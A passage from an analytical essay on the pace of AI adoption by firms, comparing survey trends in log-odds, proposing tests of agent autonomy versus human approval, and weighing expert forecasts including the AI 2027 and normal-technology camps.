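| US firms, new Census wording | 17.3% to 24.6% in 46 weeks | 0.50 |
| EU firms with at least ten employees | 13.5% to 20% in a year | 0.47 |
| British firms, according to executives | 61% to 71% in about ten months | 0.54 |
| US employees | 20% to 40% in two years | 0.49 |
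| Small-business owners in Goldman Sachs's survey | 77% to 86% in a year | 0.61 |

The agreement isn't perfect, since use among the business owners Goldman Sachs surveyed had risen by nearly 1 in log-odds the year before. But the speeds in the table are all close to 0.5, while the levels range from under 20% to 86%. This supports the St. Louis Fed's explanation that the surveys differ mostly in how they measure use. The date when adoption reaches 50% then depends largely on how use is defined. Adoption had passed 50% by early 2025 according to British executives, while the Census share probably won't reach 50% before 2028.

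All of these series count AI of any kind, so they can't distinguish rapid handover from rapid tools.

### Laggards, intensity and market share

Retailers offer a test of whether laggards follow leaders. In May 2026, about 14% of them used AI and about 17% expected to within six months, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. If their adoption kept rising at that rate, which is 0.46 a year in log-odds, retailers would take about three years to reach the 39.7% that information firms had already reached. A stall at 20% or 25% would count against the view that laggards follow leaders.

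One reading won't settle this, because the Economic Innovation Group puts the standard error of the Census figures for single sectors at 1 to 3 points. It also found that firms' expected use began to climb in August 2024, about six months before their actual use sped up. A fall in expected use among laggards could therefore be an early sign that their actual use is levelling off.

The gap is also wide among the largest companies. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that adoption has more than quadrupled from 5% in 2022. It grew very quickly in the technology sector and slowly elsewhere, though with some acceleration.

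Suppliers' records measure intensity of use better than surveys do. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to large organisations. Its text output rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and roughly fourfold at organisations that had already adopted it by June 2025. About half of the growth therefore came from existing customers. Newer models may write more text for the same job, so the amount of work done with ChatGPT at those organisations probably grew less than fourfold.

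Almost all of that text came from ordinary ChatGPT use rather than from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. At least up to March, that fits rapid adoption of AI as a tool better than rapid handover of work to agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Codex use rose sharply in the first half of 2026 but remained much less widespread than ChatGPT use. The shift to Codex was largest inside OpenAI, smaller at other organisations and smallest among individuals. If friction is holding the others back, they should reach OpenAI's level within a few years. If they settle well below it, OpenAI's staff were probably unusual.

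Evidence of selection is much harder to get. Chatterji and colleagues found that the American public companies that bought the product were already larger and more valuable than the rest, and spent more on research. If they now grow faster, those advantages may be the reason. The link PYMNTS found between AI use and growth among small businesses has the same problem.

A better study would compare firms of similar size and past growth that use the same agent, some of which drop human approval while others keep it. If yearly sales growth varied between firms with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and dropping approval added 2 points, researchers would need about 1,600 firms in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A handful of success stories, even accurate ones, can't show an effect of that size.

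Anthropic plans to make automatic approval the default for large business customers of its coding agent, which may soon create a natural experiment. Many of those firms will drop manual approval on a date they didn't choose, so researchers could compare each firm's output and errors before and after the change with less concern that the most ambitious firms had chosen to switch. If Anthropic changed the setting for different firms at different times, firms still waiting could serve as the comparison group.

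A reversal isn't always a lasting retreat from autonomous agents. A firm that replaces a bad agent with a better one hasn't retreated, and a firm that restores human approval after an accident may drop it again a year later. Sales figures after reversals would show whether selection favours agents or human review. It favours agents if firms that restore approval then lose customers to firms that don't, and human review if they gain customers.

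### What a new reading should change

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much an observation should change someone's mind. It multiplies the odds of one hypothesis against another by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second.

Suppose a study finds that AI helped with more than 12% of US working hours in 2027. Suppose the chance of this result was 60% under either of the rapid hypotheses and 10% under slow diffusion. The likelihood ratio between rapid tools and slow diffusion is then 0.6/0.1, or 6. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now give rapid tools a probability of 86%. If the study instead finds 12% or less, the ratio is 0.4/0.9, and the probability falls from 50% to 31%.

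Suppose someone starts by giving each of the three hypotheses a probability of one third. A reading above 12% lowers the probability of slow diffusion to 8% and raises that of each of the others to 46%. The reading is strong evidence that AI is spreading fast, but it doesn't help distinguish rapid handover from rapid tools, because it is equally likely under both.

A result can't help us choose between hypotheses that predict it equally well. If the Census share has a 90% chance of passing 30% by October 2027 under each of the three hypotheses, all the likelihood ratios are 1, and seeing it pass 30% shouldn't change anyone's mind. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) looks for signs that an economy of agents is on its way, and one of its hypotheses is that firms' adoption of AI is accelerating. Slow diffusion predicts this too, because adoption on an ordinary S-curve accelerates until half of firms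 have adopted.

Several surveys of the same trend shouldn't count as independent evidence. If the Census Bureau, McKinsey and Goldman Sachs all report a rise in the same quarter, multiplying the three likelihood ratios would greatly overstate the evidence.

### Forecasts that can be scored

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) has the most useful forecast here, because it covers how intensively AI is used and will be scored against a later edition of a St. Louis Fed study, or a similar study that an expert panel selects. The median of 339 experts expects generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030. The panel's figure for 2027 was 8%. The forecasts imply about 16% at the end of 2029, which is between the cut-offs for slow diffusion and the rapid hypotheses. A small play-money market on the 2027 question gave roughly even odds that the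 share would be above 10%.

LEAP's panelists have been less successful at forecasting capability. In a survey that began in April 2026, the median expert expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of just over 3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Firms' forecast of their own AI use six months ahead, by contrast, was almost exactly right. Two cases are too few to show that adoption is easier to predict than capability, and six months is a short period to forecast.

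Executives' longer-term forecasts of AI adoption look too low. In the four-country survey, 69% of firms used AI, and executives' answers implied that 75% would use it within three years, according to @IT. That is a rise of only 0.1 in log-odds per year, about a fifth of the recent British pace. Unless adoption slows sharply, it will pass 75% long before the end of 2028. The same executives expect AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over three years.

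In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI specialists, skilled forecasters and members of the public about the economy in 2030 and 2050. They described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI capability, and told respondents that real-world use might lag behind. In the moderate scenario, AI could do almost all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five days. In the rapid scenario, it would surpass people at most mental and physical tasks. Economists gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 61%, yet the median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by only 2.5% a year.

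The experts disagreed about long-run effects mostly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how soon it would arrive. So impressive new models wouldn't settle the argument, even if everyone agreed about how good they were.

Some of these forecasts are easier to score than others. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists expect the share of American adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 if progress is rapid. A fall that large would be easy to detect, though ageing would explain part of it. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects that AI will add 1.5% to GDP by 2035, and at most 0.2 percentage points to growth in any one year. A boom could refute that forecast, but so small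 an effect would be hard to confirm from ordinary GDP figures.

Forecasters also have to make clear what their numbers mean. LEAP asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each progress scenario in 2030. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the answers may not be probabilities of the scenarios. Someone certain that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" would answer 30%, even if they didn't think slow progress had a 30% chance of happening.

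#### Narayanan and Kapoor, and the authors of *AI 2027*

Narayanan and Kapoor have made few dated predictions. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* reports that the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has AI taking over AI research and quickly transforming the world, has often asked them what 2027 will look like. They answer that it will look much like 2025, and they think detailed scenarios for later years make sense only within the other side's worldview. Kapoor's *In 2025, AI Adoption Will Continue to Lag Innovation* predicted that adoption would be far slower than forecasts of an economic revolution implied, but gave no threshold. The Census share then grew by 68% in a year but was still only around 10%, so both sides could claim to have been right.

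The two camps were more specific together. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement in the magazine Asterisk, agree on several predictions:

- Strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do as well as they can, but faster and cheaper, will probably not arrive before 2029.
- In early 2029 people will still do most jobs, and AI will not be able to discover new science independently.
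- Until strong AGI arrives, AI will spread through the economy fairly gradually and will mostly function as a tool.

They also agree that it wouldn't surprise them if AI still couldn't book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. This is a weak prediction, since it doesn't say that such a failure is likely.

The statement followed a two-day workshop in July 2025, where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Most events before 2029 should therefore be about equally likely under both views. Low adoption today is not evidence against *AI 2027*, because its authors also expect gradual diffusion at this stage. The disagreement begins with stronger systems. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists.

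The shared prediction that AI "won't be capable of operating autonomously for long periods" before strong AGI already looks doubtful. Six months after the statement, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticised Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, since the prompt turned out to be thousands of lines long. But they also described mounting evidence that agents can work for very long periods on certain kinds of tasks with little or no human help. Because both camps signed the prediction, its failure would not favour either side.

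The statement does give one condition under which the normal-technology view would fail, which is if strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade. Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, think this more likely than not. In November 2025, their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively, each two to four years later than when the scenario was published. A median is a weak commitment on its own, since Kokotajlo thought strong AGI about as likely to come after 2030 as before. By 2035, though, the outcome should be strong evidence for one side.

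### Data that nobody yet collects

Several of the most informative tests need records that no public source provides:

- The share of work that AI completes with no person approving the result, by industry. Surveys of working hours miss it, because a job that an agent does alone takes up nobody's hours.
- The dates on which firms remove, loosen or restore human approval, linked to their later sales, prices, errors and survival.
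- Abandoned agents, and the reasons for abandoning them. A firm that tried an agent and gave up answers "no" to a survey of current use, just like a firm that never tried one.
- How often reviewers at ordinary firms catch planted errors, which Anthropic measured only with paid testers.
- The time from a capability's first appearance to its routine use, for the same list of jobs with each new generation of models.
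- How many new firms start without human approval, and how many of them fail.

The Census Bureau could fill some of these gaps fairly cheaply. It surveys the same businesses for a year, so it could count those that switch from "yes" to "no". Asking whether a person approves AI's work before it takes effect would begin to distinguish rapid handover of work to AI from rapid adoption of AI tools. To test selection, the Bureau would also have to track sales at these firms, including those that close, for several years after the survey ends.
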